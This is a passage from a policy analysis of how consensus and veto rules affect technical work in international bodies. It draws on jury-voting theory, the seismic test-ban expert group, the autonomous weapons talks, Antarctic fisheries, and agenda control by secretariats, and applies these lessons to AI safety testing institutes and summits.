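| One proposal in ten is contentious | 19% | 40% |
| Members object independently | 40% | 87% |
| Objections overlap as little as possible | 50% | 100% |

In the second row, which seems the most realistic of the four, each member objects to a contentious proposal with probability 41% and to an ordinary one with probability 1%. Ten members then block fewer than one in ten ordinary proposals but more than 99% of contentious ones. The row's averages look encouraging because they don't show this difference. A consensus forum could therefore pass most of what it considered and still never publish anything on the subjects governments care about.

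Rivalry has the opposite effect. If one government tends to object to what another likes, their objections rarely coincide, and the result moves towards the bottom row. Adding a tenth ally to nine others hardly changes the odds, but adding a rival may change them a lot. For the same average objection rate, the forum also loses slightly more proposals when some members object more often than others. If nine members object to 2% of proposals and one objects to 32%, the forum loses 43%.

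The value of p is also not fixed. Objecting alone hurts a government's diplomatic standing, so it may keep quiet in the hope that another government will object first. Drafters also learn what will fail and stop proposing it. A forum's record of blocked proposals therefore understates the effect of the veto, and a forum may have no blocked proposals only because its drafters are cautious.

### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

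Scientists who have to agree on a finding face a different problem from members who already know what they think of a proposal, because each scientist holds only part of the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that a demanding rule can make them less careful about announcing only what all the evidence supports.

Suppose three jurors are judging a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately sees a clue that is right 80% of the time. They consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal. They vote without talking to each other, and conviction requires all three votes.

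A juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. When they both do, and if they are voting as their clues suggest, there are two clues of guilt against her one of innocence, so the defendant is guilty with probability 80%. She should therefore vote to convict, despite her own clue.

If every juror always reasoned that way, though, the votes would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer hold. In equilibrium, a juror whose clue points to innocence votes to convict two times in seven. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 7.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% if everyone had followed their clue, and acquits a guilty one 37% of the time. With a majority vote, honest voting is stable in this example, and each error happens 10.4% of the time. Enlarging the unanimous jury to twelve raises wrongful convictions to about 14%.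 Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that unanimity may produce many errors of both kinds, and that wrongful convictions may become more common as the jury grows.

The result depends on the numbers. If the three jurors would convict only when at least 90% sure, two clues of guilt against one of innocence would not be enough, and they would vote honestly. People do seem to reason strategically at least some of the time. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an equivalent task with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individuals' votes better than the groups' decisions.

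### Does talking first fix it?

Real jurors and scientists discuss the evidence before they decide. If the three jurors shared their clues before voting, they would all have the same evidence, and if they also weighed it the same way, they would reach the right verdict under any rule. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) makes this argument for juries that can hold a non-binding straw poll first, and a separate argument for juries whose failure to agree leads to a mistrial. Under the conditions it identifies, jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

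The weak point is the assumption that jurors want the same thing. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) models jurors who require different amounts of evidence. A cautious juror convicts only if all three clues point to guilt, while a severe juror convicts if any of them does. No juror knows the others' types, and the jury takes a straw poll on the clues before it votes.

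Suppose three jurors must all agree to convict, and a severe juror has a clue that points to innocence. Her report matters only if the other two have reported clues that point to guilt and at least one of them is cautious. If she tells the truth, the cautious juror will vote to acquit, but if she claims that her clue points to guilt, all three will convict, which is what she wants when two clues point to guilt. She risks nothing by lying, because if the others' clues turn out to favour innocence, she can still block a conviction with her own vote.

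Majority rule removes that protection. If both of the other jurors are severe and have clues of innocence, her lie will persuade them to convict a defendant whom all three would have acquitted, and she cannot block the conviction, so she has to weigh the two risks. If clues are right 80% of the time, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula implies that both types of juror will report honestly when each colleague has between about a 36% and a 64% chance of being cautious.

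Their general theorem is that, under unanimity, members can be relied on to share everything only if it is common knowledge that they would always agree once they had seen all the evidence. Such a committee could be just as honest under any other rule, so unanimity has no advantage of its own in getting members to share what they know.

### From jurors to evaluators

Suppose several AI testing institutes must agree before a forum warns that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and each has private results. An institute that favours warnings would have a reason to overstate its results, since it could withdraw its support later. An institute that requires overwhelming evidence could object. The forum would then receive exaggerated evidence and issue few warnings.

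The jury theorems model jurors who cannot verify what the others say, so their relevance here depends on whether the institutes can check one another's claims. The institutes that tested Llama exchanged code and output logs, and Singapore's score changed when they did. It is hard to exaggerate a result when another institute can rerun the code. The theorems therefore have little force for open-weight models and public benchmarks, but much more for tests of biological or cyber capabilities, where an institute might report a conclusion and say that it cannot share the transcripts.

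The theorems are also a poor argument for replacing consensus with voting. Majority rule encouraged honesty in the example only because jurors were unsure of each other's leanings. Austen-Smith and Feddersen explain that when members' preferences are known and different, Coughlan's analysis implies that no voting rule guarantees members will share everything they know. Everybody at an AI meeting knows roughly what the American and Chinese governments would like a test of an American or a Chinese model to show. Changing the voting rule would end the veto but would not by itself make the delegations candid.

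Experts also have options that jurors lack. They can report a range, print a dissent, or call a matter unresolved, as the Network did with its five open questions. If they disagree, they can run another test, which makes them more like Coughlan's jury, where mistrials are possible, than like a jury that must acquit if it isn't unanimous. Many scientists would also be ashamed to misreport a result, whatever the incentives. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) reports that Feddersen was himself studying what happens when voters have ethical motives, though he still thought that unanimity promotes discussion less well than some people had supposed.

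Requiring unanimity might, however, make some committees more truthful. Under majority rule, a member who would rather not be responsible for an unwelcome finding may stay silent and leave it to the others, which isn't possible when everyone must agree. This seems to describe an awkward ethics committee better than two governments defending their companies, but the possibility is enough to rule out any claim that unanimity always suppresses evidence.

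### Starting a test, running it, and reporting it

When officials say that technical work should proceed "by consensus", they may mean agreement on whether to start a test, how to run it, or what to say about it, both to other institutes and in publications. A veto does different damage at each step.

A veto on starting a test is less drastic than it looks. It can prevent any data from being collected, but the objector does not yet know the result, and the others can go ahead if participation is voluntary. The forum then loses breadth and perhaps some prestige. If the test depends on something only the objector can provide, such as access to an unreleased model, its refusal is final. That would be much the same under majority rule, because the objector would still control the model.

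Vetoes over method are mostly a nuisance. If two institutes cannot agree on a prompt, they can use both and report both scores. The difference may be informative, as it was when the British and American teams scored Llama nine points apart on reading comprehension. Some vetoes do real harm. A government could insist on a benchmark so easy that every model passes, or refuse to include a language in which a domestic company's safeguards are weak. But outside scientists can see such choices in the published method and criticise them.

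A veto over the report does the most damage, because the objector has already seen the result. Suppose a forum wants to test 100 models, 20 of which have a serious flaw. If vetoes at the start stop 40 tests at random, the forum publishes 60 results, and about 12 of them, still 20%, show the flaw. Now suppose all 100 tests go ahead, but governments block three-quarters of the bad results. The forum publishes 85 results, of which 5 show the flaw. Although it has published more, readers will conclude that only about 6% of models are flawed, and they cannot correct for this without knowing what is missing.

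Under a consensus rule, any member can block a joint report. If each institute may still publish its own results, a veto removes only the joint endorsement. That loss matters when readers need to know that rivals accept the finding, but the evidence is still available. A consensus rule is therefore much less dangerous in a forum whose members keep the right to publish alone. Vetoes before testing begins can also keep unfavourable findings from being produced, since a government can often guess which tests will go badly and object to those.

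As a precaution, governments could agree by consensus on the method, access to logs and a publication date before anyone has seen a score. They would then have no further decision to take. Preregistration, which the Network's members discussed after the Llama pilot, would achieve part of this. It would also restore some of the veil of ignorance under which members choose a rule in Maggi and Morelli's model.

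Trade diplomats did something similar with legal findings when they created the WTO in 1995. Under the GATT, a panel's ruling took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser can almost never block it. But appointments to the WTO's appeals body still required consensus. The United States blocked them, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a case.

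## How has technical work fared in bodies that decide by consensus?

Three consensus bodies with hostile members have run long enough to show how a veto affects experts' work. The first was a group of seismologists who spent the later Cold War working out how to detect nuclear tests. The second is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which are closer to AI in subject. The third is the commission that regulates fishing around Antarctica, where following the scientists' advice costs governments money.

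### Seismologists under the disarmament conference

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. A ban on nuclear tests therefore depended on seismologists being able to tell the two apart from thousands of kilometres away, and on governments believing them.

Early technical talks on a nuclear test ban went badly. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a conference in the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives a similar example from Geneva in 1958, where experts discussed a network of about 170 listening posts. The network would have failed to identify about a tenth of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit those sites. The Soviets estimated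 that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Each estimate suited the side that offered it, since Moscow wanted few inspections on its soil and Washington wanted many.

Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. After that year's meeting, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that these meetings would never produce anything concrete and that the experts needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, now called the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

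The Group of Scientific Experts had to specify a monitoring system by choosing seismic stations, linking them, and working out how data centres should process their recordings. Governments did not ask it whether a test ban was a good idea or whether anyone was cheating. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, recalls that they confined it to seismology "for political reasons", and that its work committed nobody to negotiate. Experts from 27 countries, including both Germanys, India and Pakistan, attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session and joined in 1977.

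The experts wrote papers, alone or with colleagues from other countries, and the group's scientific secretary combined them into a report. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre, was the secretary for all twenty years (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). All participants had to agree on every report, data format and test procedure, according to North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. The group had only two chairmen, and Dahlman was the second.

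The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations and two levels of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full trace of the ground's movement, which stations would send only on request. The group then tried the design in three large technical tests, GSETT-1, -2 and -3.

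| Test | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data centres | What stations sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Level I measurements |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra | Measurements and waveform segments |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 by the end | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | Arlington | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |

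The technical work continued when political relations were poor. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States held separate test-ban talks in the late 1970s that ended without a treaty, but the group kept meeting about twice a year. It sent its third report to governments with the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 9 March 1984* (1984), and seven months later centres in Moscow and Arlington were analysing the same earthquakes.

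In 1991 the four centres took turns merging everyone's results into one list of events. This was so difficult that the group decided a future system should have only one centre. The United States offered to host it and paid for it, at an estimated $30 million a year. In the third test the centre's analysts located 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. They published a list for every day except for one week in May 1995, when a database failed.

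At the start of 1995, analysts were issuing daily lists of events within 48 hours, so governments had no time to negotiate over the entries. The participants had agreed on the procedure by consensus and then let the analysts follow it. If 60 governments had needed to approve every event, and each had objected to only one in 10,000, they would have delayed about 27% of the lists.

This is a very good record by the four tests of insulation. Meetings took place, the experts did their testing, rival states stayed, and I know of no evidence that a government altered a published result.

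 The accounts come from participants, however, who had reason to remember the group fondly.

Consensus also had drawbacks. North and Stead mention "long-standing objections" to sending continuous waveforms in real time, which disappeared only with the political changes around the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had proposed exchanging some waveform data in 1986, soon after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Slow communications explain part of the delay, since countries in 1984 were still sending measurements over a telex network built for weather reports. Limiting the group to seismology may also have held back other detection methods. When negotiators wrote the treaty, methods for detecting radioactive noble gases and very low-frequency sound were, in Dahlman's words, "in their infancy", and neither field had had such a group working on it.

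### The treaty that consensus could not pass

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996 and based the treaty's seismic monitoring on the group's design. In August 1996 India blocked consensus on the text, objecting that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm and could not take effect unless India ratified it. The Conference therefore could not adopt the treaty or forward it as an agreed text.

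Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India cast one of the three votes against. Its scientists had attended the expert group since the first session, but twenty years of technical agreement had not committed their government to anything.

The vote got around one veto, but any of 44 named states, including India, can still block the treaty because it takes effect only when all of them have ratified it. Several still have not. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, the UN disarmament research institute's history of the negotiation, attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles.

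Monitoring hardly suffered when India blocked the test-ban treaty. The experts' third trial of the system was already running, and it continued for more than three years afterwards. Its software then went to a new organisation in Vienna, which had certified 303 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities by the time Ringdal and colleagues finished their book in 2021. The network detected India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and all six of North Korea's between 2006 and 2017. The treaty is not in force, but it has a working detection system, largely because the experts had built and tested one before the diplomats failed to agree.

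### Autonomous weapons, where the experts negotiate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, its members have also discussed weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Most of this work takes place in a group of governmental experts, which decides by consensus, as do the convention's conferences.

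In 2019 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed a set of principles on autonomous weapons, including that international law applies to them and that humans remain responsible for their use. At the convention's review conference two years later, members could agree on little more than reaffirming those principles and sending the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* ("International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots") reports that the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change.

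Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who has chaired the group since 2024, tried to keep the drafting moving with a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises during discussions to reflect where delegations seem to be converging. Delegations do not formally adopt each version, so they can work on the wording without conceding anything, and no single government can veto a revision. But a rolling text has no legal force, and turning it into an agreement still requires consensus.

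That decision was due at the November 2026 review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

Some of the obstruction was about procedure rather than weapons. Diplomats cited in The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) said Russian objections over procedural rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that negotiators then argued over a few words through the last night. They finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

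States gave the expert group on autonomous weapons two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, News, 2026). She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention. That review was separate from the work on autonomous weapons and concerned weapons already in use.

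The autonomous weapons talks meet only two of the four criteria for insulating technical work. Meetings continue, and the rival military powers still attend. But the group does not test weapons, and it has no findings separate from the text its members are negotiating, so a government can block the group's entire output by blocking one sentence.

Consensus is only one reason for this. Governments asked the group for rules when they could have asked for measurements, such as how often a targeting system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. It is also unclear how much a vote would have achieved. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that, a month earlier in a UN committee, 163 states had backed negotiations. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as some observers now suggest, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless those countries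 joined.

### Antarctic fisheries, where the dispute reached the scientists

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets catch limits and creates marine reserves by consensus among its 27 members, which include China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Its founding convention requires it to use the best scientific information available and to be cautious where the science is uncertain (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*). A scientific committee, made up of the members' own scientists, advises it.

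Members have fought over toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish, largely on statistical grounds. In 2026 Britain proposed catch limits around South Georgia, where the fishery closed in 2023, according to Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами* ("Krill caught between nets and bans"). Russia wanted international longline surveys first, so that stock estimates would not depend on data from fishing vessels, and the limits failed. Russia also blocked a stricter tagging standard, which would have required the sizes of tagged fish to match the sizes in the catch more closely, and asked for a full analysis of the tags already released and recovered. In another area, a five-country research programme has been stalled since 2018, and Russia wants standard fishing gear and a randomised sampling plan before it resumes.

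These are reasonable things for a scientist to ask. Data from fishing vessels can mislead, because crews fish where they expect to find fish. An outsider cannot easily tell whether Russia wants better evidence or to stop the measure, and the consensus rule does not require Russia to say in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

In 2025, two CCAMLR members refused to list a patch of seafloor as vulnerable despite video of fragile animals there. Members had accepted similar evidence for 11 earlier sites, so the refusal does not look much like ordinary scientific caution. This account comes from the conservation group WWF, in Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025), and does not give the two members' reasons.

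The longest argument has been over krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. CCAMLR's nominal limit for the Atlantic sector is 5.61 million tonnes a year, but an interim cap stops fishing at 620,000 tonnes. From 2009 another measure spread that catch over several areas so that fleets would not strip one feeding ground. In 2024 China and Russia blocked the measure's renewal and it lapsed, though the cap stayed in force. Fleets reached the cap early for the first time in 2025, and did so again in 2026.

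The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens when members fail to agree. For toothfish around South Georgia, there is then no agreed catch limit. For krill, a protection ended because it had an expiry date and members did not agree to extend it. Consensus has also held back the fishing industry. Norway wanted a higher krill limit in 2026 and could not get one, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*.

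CCAMLR's disputes have extended to its scientific committee. Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ* ("Russia defended its interests at the CCAMLR session"), citing Russia's fisheries institute, reports that in 2026 neither the committee nor the commission reached consensus on new krill rules for the Antarctic Peninsula. Russian scientists said there was no scientific basis for linking those rules to a proposed reserve, while the proposal's supporters cite more than 150 studies.

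China and Russia blocked the reserve again. CCAMLR promised a network of reserves in 2009 and has created two, the last in 2016. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*, which carries a statement from conservation groups, reports that five proposals are still awaiting approval, including one from China.

Some technical proposals do succeed. In 2026 the scientific committee supported revising a rule that required observers to measure 200 krill every three days. Russia had complained that the rule ignored how much krill vary in size, and no one's quota depended on the change.

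The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) still meets every year, with both Russia and Ukraine attending, and some of its research continues. It does worst at passing scientific results to the commission unaltered, because when its scientists cannot agree, they send no common advice, although their reports record the competing positions.

### What separated the seismologists from the others

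Rival members stayed in all three bodies, as defenders of consensus would expect. But bodies whose members walked out early are less likely to leave a long record, so the sample is biased in favor of consensus. Consensus cannot explain why the seismologists produced so much more usable work than the other two bodies, because all three decided by consensus.

The seismologists' narrow mandate helped, but CCAMLR's subject is fairly narrow too. It mattered more that the seismologists specified how to measure an event and left governments to decide what it meant. The treaty kept this division. The Vienna centre publishes data that help states screen out earthquakes, but it does not identify an event as a nuclear test, and member states judge for themselves whether someone has broken the treaty. CCAMLR's scientists are much closer to the decision, since their advice can become the next season's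 catch limit.

Export controls have the same problem. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus which arms and dual-use technologies to put on its control lists. Updating a list takes technical judgement, but a new entry can restrict trade. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that other countries have accused Russia of blocking updates.

The seismologists' work was also useful even to countries with no interest in a test ban, because their bulletins improved the earthquake catalogues of the US Geological Survey and the International Seismological Centre. Most of the events recorded in their tests were earthquakes, which embarrass no government. A krill limit, by contrast, reduces the catch of particular fleets, and a weapons ban restricts some armies more than others.

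Finally, each side could check the data. In 1984, centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington analysed the same measurements. When the group later moved to a single centre in the United States, other countries could still get the raw data from it.

Independent stations could settle a dispute between the superpowers. American officials had suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of underground tests. In a joint experiment in 1988, the two countries set off explosions of similar yield. A Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one, which seemed to indicate a far larger Soviet bomb. NORSAR's scientists then used a different type of seismic wave, allowed for the local geology, and found the Soviet test consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues report no further sign of controversy over yields.

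This advantage is the hardest to reproduce for AI. Seismic waves from a Soviet test reached Norway whether or not the Soviet government approved. The Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that a comparison with American and Soviet records, made after the Cold War, showed that NORSAR had registered all their tests. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers gives off no comparable signal. Open-weight models are closer to the seismic case, because any institute can repeat a test on them.

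### Did the superpowers simply want it to work?

A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that the seismic group succeeded because Washington and Moscow wanted it to, and that its procedure made no difference. The United States wanted to watch Soviet tests, and had spent about $450 million on seismic research by 1970. It paid for NORSAR's original array of instruments and later for the data centre in Arlington. Ringdal and colleagues themselves partly credit the political climate of the 1990s for the third test's success.

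But for most of the group's life, the superpowers did not want a test-ban treaty, or at least not enough to negotiate one. About fourteen years passed between the end of the three-power talks and the start of negotiations in the Conference. In those years the superpowers supported research that committed them to nothing. The reason was partly procedural, since the mandate made it easy for a reluctant government to take part.

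The years before 1976 offer a rough comparison. The same rivals were already sending experts to Geneva to discuss the same science, but without a permanent group they never built a shared system. The work of the 1958 experts was also tied much more closely to political bargaining, because their estimates affected how many inspections a treaty would need. Relations between the superpowers and the quality of instruments both improved over those years, so the new format does not explain all of the later progress.

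Dahlman attributes the group's success to its long mandate, its stable leadership and its formal link to a political body, which made governments more willing to pay for stations and tests. The consensus rule probably reassured Moscow that nobody could issue a report over its objections, though there was no version of the group that decided by vote to compare it with.

The delay over waveforms suggests that the superpowers' interests limited what the group could do, but within those limits its design mattered. A similar group for AI would fail if Washington and Beijing are determined to avoid comparable test results. If they are undecided, they could join one without promising to act on its findings, as the Soviet Union did in 1977.

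## Can a secretariat keep disputes off the technical agenda?

For twenty years, one Norwegian scientist combined the seismologists' papers into the group's reports. Governments had made his job easier by limiting the group to seismology before it first met. An AI forum with a vaguer mandate might rely on its secretariat to keep disputes over export controls or human rights out of a workshop on testing. A secretariat usually has several ways to do this, which differ in detail between forums, but members can overrule most of them.

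| Task | What the secretariat usually does | Whether members must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agenda | Lists the items before the meeting | Yes. Members adopt the agenda at the opening and can often add to it |
| Document deadlines | Sets the date by which papers must arrive | Not each time, though members can waive a deadline |
| Order of items | Plans the timetable with the chair | Rarely by a formal decision, but any delegation can object |
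| First drafts | Writes the text that delegations then amend | Not to the drafting, but members must adopt the final text |
| Choice of experts | Suggests speakers, authors and reviewers | Often. Many governments insist on nominating or approving them |
| Record | Writes the report of the meeting | Yes for an agreed report, no for a chair's summary |

Suppose a delegation wants to discuss chip export controls at a workshop on testing AI agents. The secretariat can leave the subject off the draft agenda or schedule it late on the last afternoon. It can reject a paper that misses the deadline, invite engineers who know nothing about export controls, and limit the record of the matter to one line. None of this needs a vote, and a delegation that cares only mildly about the subject may not object.

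A determined delegation can object when the meeting adopts its agenda, though in some bodies it doesn't need to. The UN Secretary-General draws up the General Assembly's provisional agenda, but the Assembly's rules require him to include any item a member state proposes. The ILO had a power to withhold resolutions, but its officials never used it.

Writing the first draft is probably the most useful of these powers for technical work. Most delegations lack the staff to write a rival text, so they edit the one they are given. In the Network, a member has had this advantage, since the guidance on evaluations drew heavily on American drafts.

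### What control of the agenda is worth

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official body proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed in advance. When that level is very low, voters will accept a bigger budget than most of them want.

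The same reasoning applies to a forum that currently runs no joint tests. Its secretariat proposes how many to run each year and wants 10. The three members want 2, 5 and 8. Each member judges a proposal by its distance from the number it wants, and accepts anything at least as good as no tests. The member who wants 2 will therefore accept up to 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. The members who want 5 and 8 will accept up to 10 and 16.

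Under majority rule, the secretariat needs the support of only two of the three members, so it proposes 10 and gets it. Under consensus, it needs all three and can get only 4. The consensus rule therefore weakens the secretariat that was supposed to protect the technical work.

The secretariat does even worse if members can amend its proposal, as they usually can. Under majority rule they would settle on 5, since two of the three prefer it to any other number. Under consensus they would end up between 2 and 4, because everyone would like more than 1 and the least enthusiastic member would block 5.

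The results also depend on the default, which is what happens if members agree on nothing. In the last two rows of the table, the assumed default is an existing programme of 10 tests a year, which continues until members change it.

| Rule | Default | Result if only the secretariat can propose | Result if members can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 tests | 10 | 5 |
| Consensus | 0 tests | 4 | 2 to 4 |
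| Majority | 10 tests | 10 | 5 |
| Consensus | 10 tests | 10 | 6 to 8 |

With a default of 10, the member who wants 8 would veto any cut below 6. The consensus rule then protects the programme, even though all three members would have preferred a smaller one. In this example, a favourable default protects the technical work better than a monopoly on drafting does. But members must first agree to the standing programme, so it has to be set up early, while they are still enthusiastic or at least not yet quarrelling.

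The model is about persuading members to do something, but a secretariat that wants to keep a dispute off the agenda prefers that nothing happen. If adding an item requires consensus, one friendly member can block the dispute, so the secretariat needs little power. But the member with the grievance can retaliate by refusing to adopt the rest of the agenda. Climate negotiators have lost days of technical work this way.

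Even a skilled secretariat cannot remove that threat, but a different default could. Members could adopt the technical agenda a year ahead, or agree that the last agenda applies until they adopt a new one. The aggrieved delegation could still complain and keep its engineers at home, but it could not stop the others from meeting.

### What researchers have found about chairs and secretariats

In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg compared chairs of negotiations in the EU, in world trade talks and at UN environmental conferences. He found that chairs make agreement more likely, partly because they manage the agenda and partly because delegations tell them in confidence what they would accept. The same advantages may let chairs steer a meeting towards the result they prefer.

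Tallberg's earlier study of the EU's rotating presidency, *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003), treats keeping a subject off the agenda as a distinct power. Governments can use it selfishly, as Germany did when it held the presidency in early 1999 and delayed a decision on a law that would have made carmakers pay for scrapping old cars. A government that chaired an AI forum could do the same for a developer whose model was about to get a bad result.

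Secretariats have less room to act openly. Joanna Depledge, who worked in the UN climate secretariat, described in *A Special Relationship* (2007) how its staff and the chairs of the talks depended on each other. The staff had the expertise and remembered earlier rounds, but they had to appear impartial, so they relied on the chair to put their ideas forward. A capable secretariat with a weak or hostile chair may therefore achieve little.

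Sikina Jinnah's *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014) argues that secretariats have the most influence when governments have not yet formed firm preferences and when nobody else could easily do the staff's work. Its cases come from biodiversity, the wildlife trade and the WTO, mostly where treaties overlap.

If she is right, a secretariat will be weakest in the disputes it is supposed to keep out. The American and Chinese governments have firm preferences about export controls, and probably about how their own companies' models score. They are less likely to have a position on how to translate a prompt into Telugu, so the staff could do a lot there. The testing institutes also have most of the expertise, which makes an AI secretariat easy to replace. It could make itself harder to replace by keeping things every institute needs, such as shared testing software and the logs from earlier exercises.

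### A coordinator and a travelling summit

AI forums have mostly worked without permanent international staff. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) reports that in the Network's first months, the British and American institutes organised meetings and passed information between members at their own governments' expense, sometimes with help from bodies such as the US State Department. When the members made Britain coordinator in December 2025, they formalised a job it was already doing.

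This arrangement suits a small group of allies. The coordinator works alongside people who run evaluations, so understands the work, and the members don't have to negotiate a shared budget. But it depends on one government's funding. The ILO had to cut posts when the United States left and stopped paying. If Britain lost interest in the Network, the members could lose their whole coordinating staff at once. A British coordinator would also do little to reassure China if it ever joined.

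Each AI summit depends even more on a single government, because the host organises it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) found that each summit had largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. It invited 28 participants, including China, to the first day and a smaller group to a leaders' session on the second. South Korea and Britain kept that format in 2024.

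France renamed the 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, added subjects such as culture and the future of work, and expected more than 90 countries to attend. India followed with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

A wider agenda gave more governments a reason to come, and Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a meeting only about risk can look too negative. But no government had to argue for dropping safety as the main theme, because each host starts with an almost empty agenda. Supporters of safety must therefore secure its place again each time, as in the agenda-setter model with a default of zero and a new setter each year.

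France controlled the agenda but did not get an agreed text either. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The refusals do not seem to have harmed joint testing. The Network presented its exercise on languages and hacking at the same summit, and its members could publish the exercise without the leaders' statement.

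### The UN's summary in place of a treaty text

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids such refusals by having its two co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate or sign. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) records that the Assembly set up the Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Governments tightly controlled the organisers' powers. A June 2025 United Nations draft would have let the co-chairs identify the main topics. It also asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources", which meant no new money. Another version asked for two more diplomats to lead consultations on a full resolution on AI governance. *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy, reports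 that negotiators replaced this request in July.

Governments had written seven subjects into the resolution. The organisers grouped these into four clusters, which the United Nations listed before the meeting: the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights. The organisers could therefore decide how to combine the subjects but had little say in choosing them.

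In October 2025, the President of the General Assembly announced that the co-chairs would be Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the office of the UN's technology envoy shared the secretariat.

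The organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills or institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The agenda could therefore have depended on whose answers the organisers weighed most heavily, and secretariats make that sort of choice without a vote.

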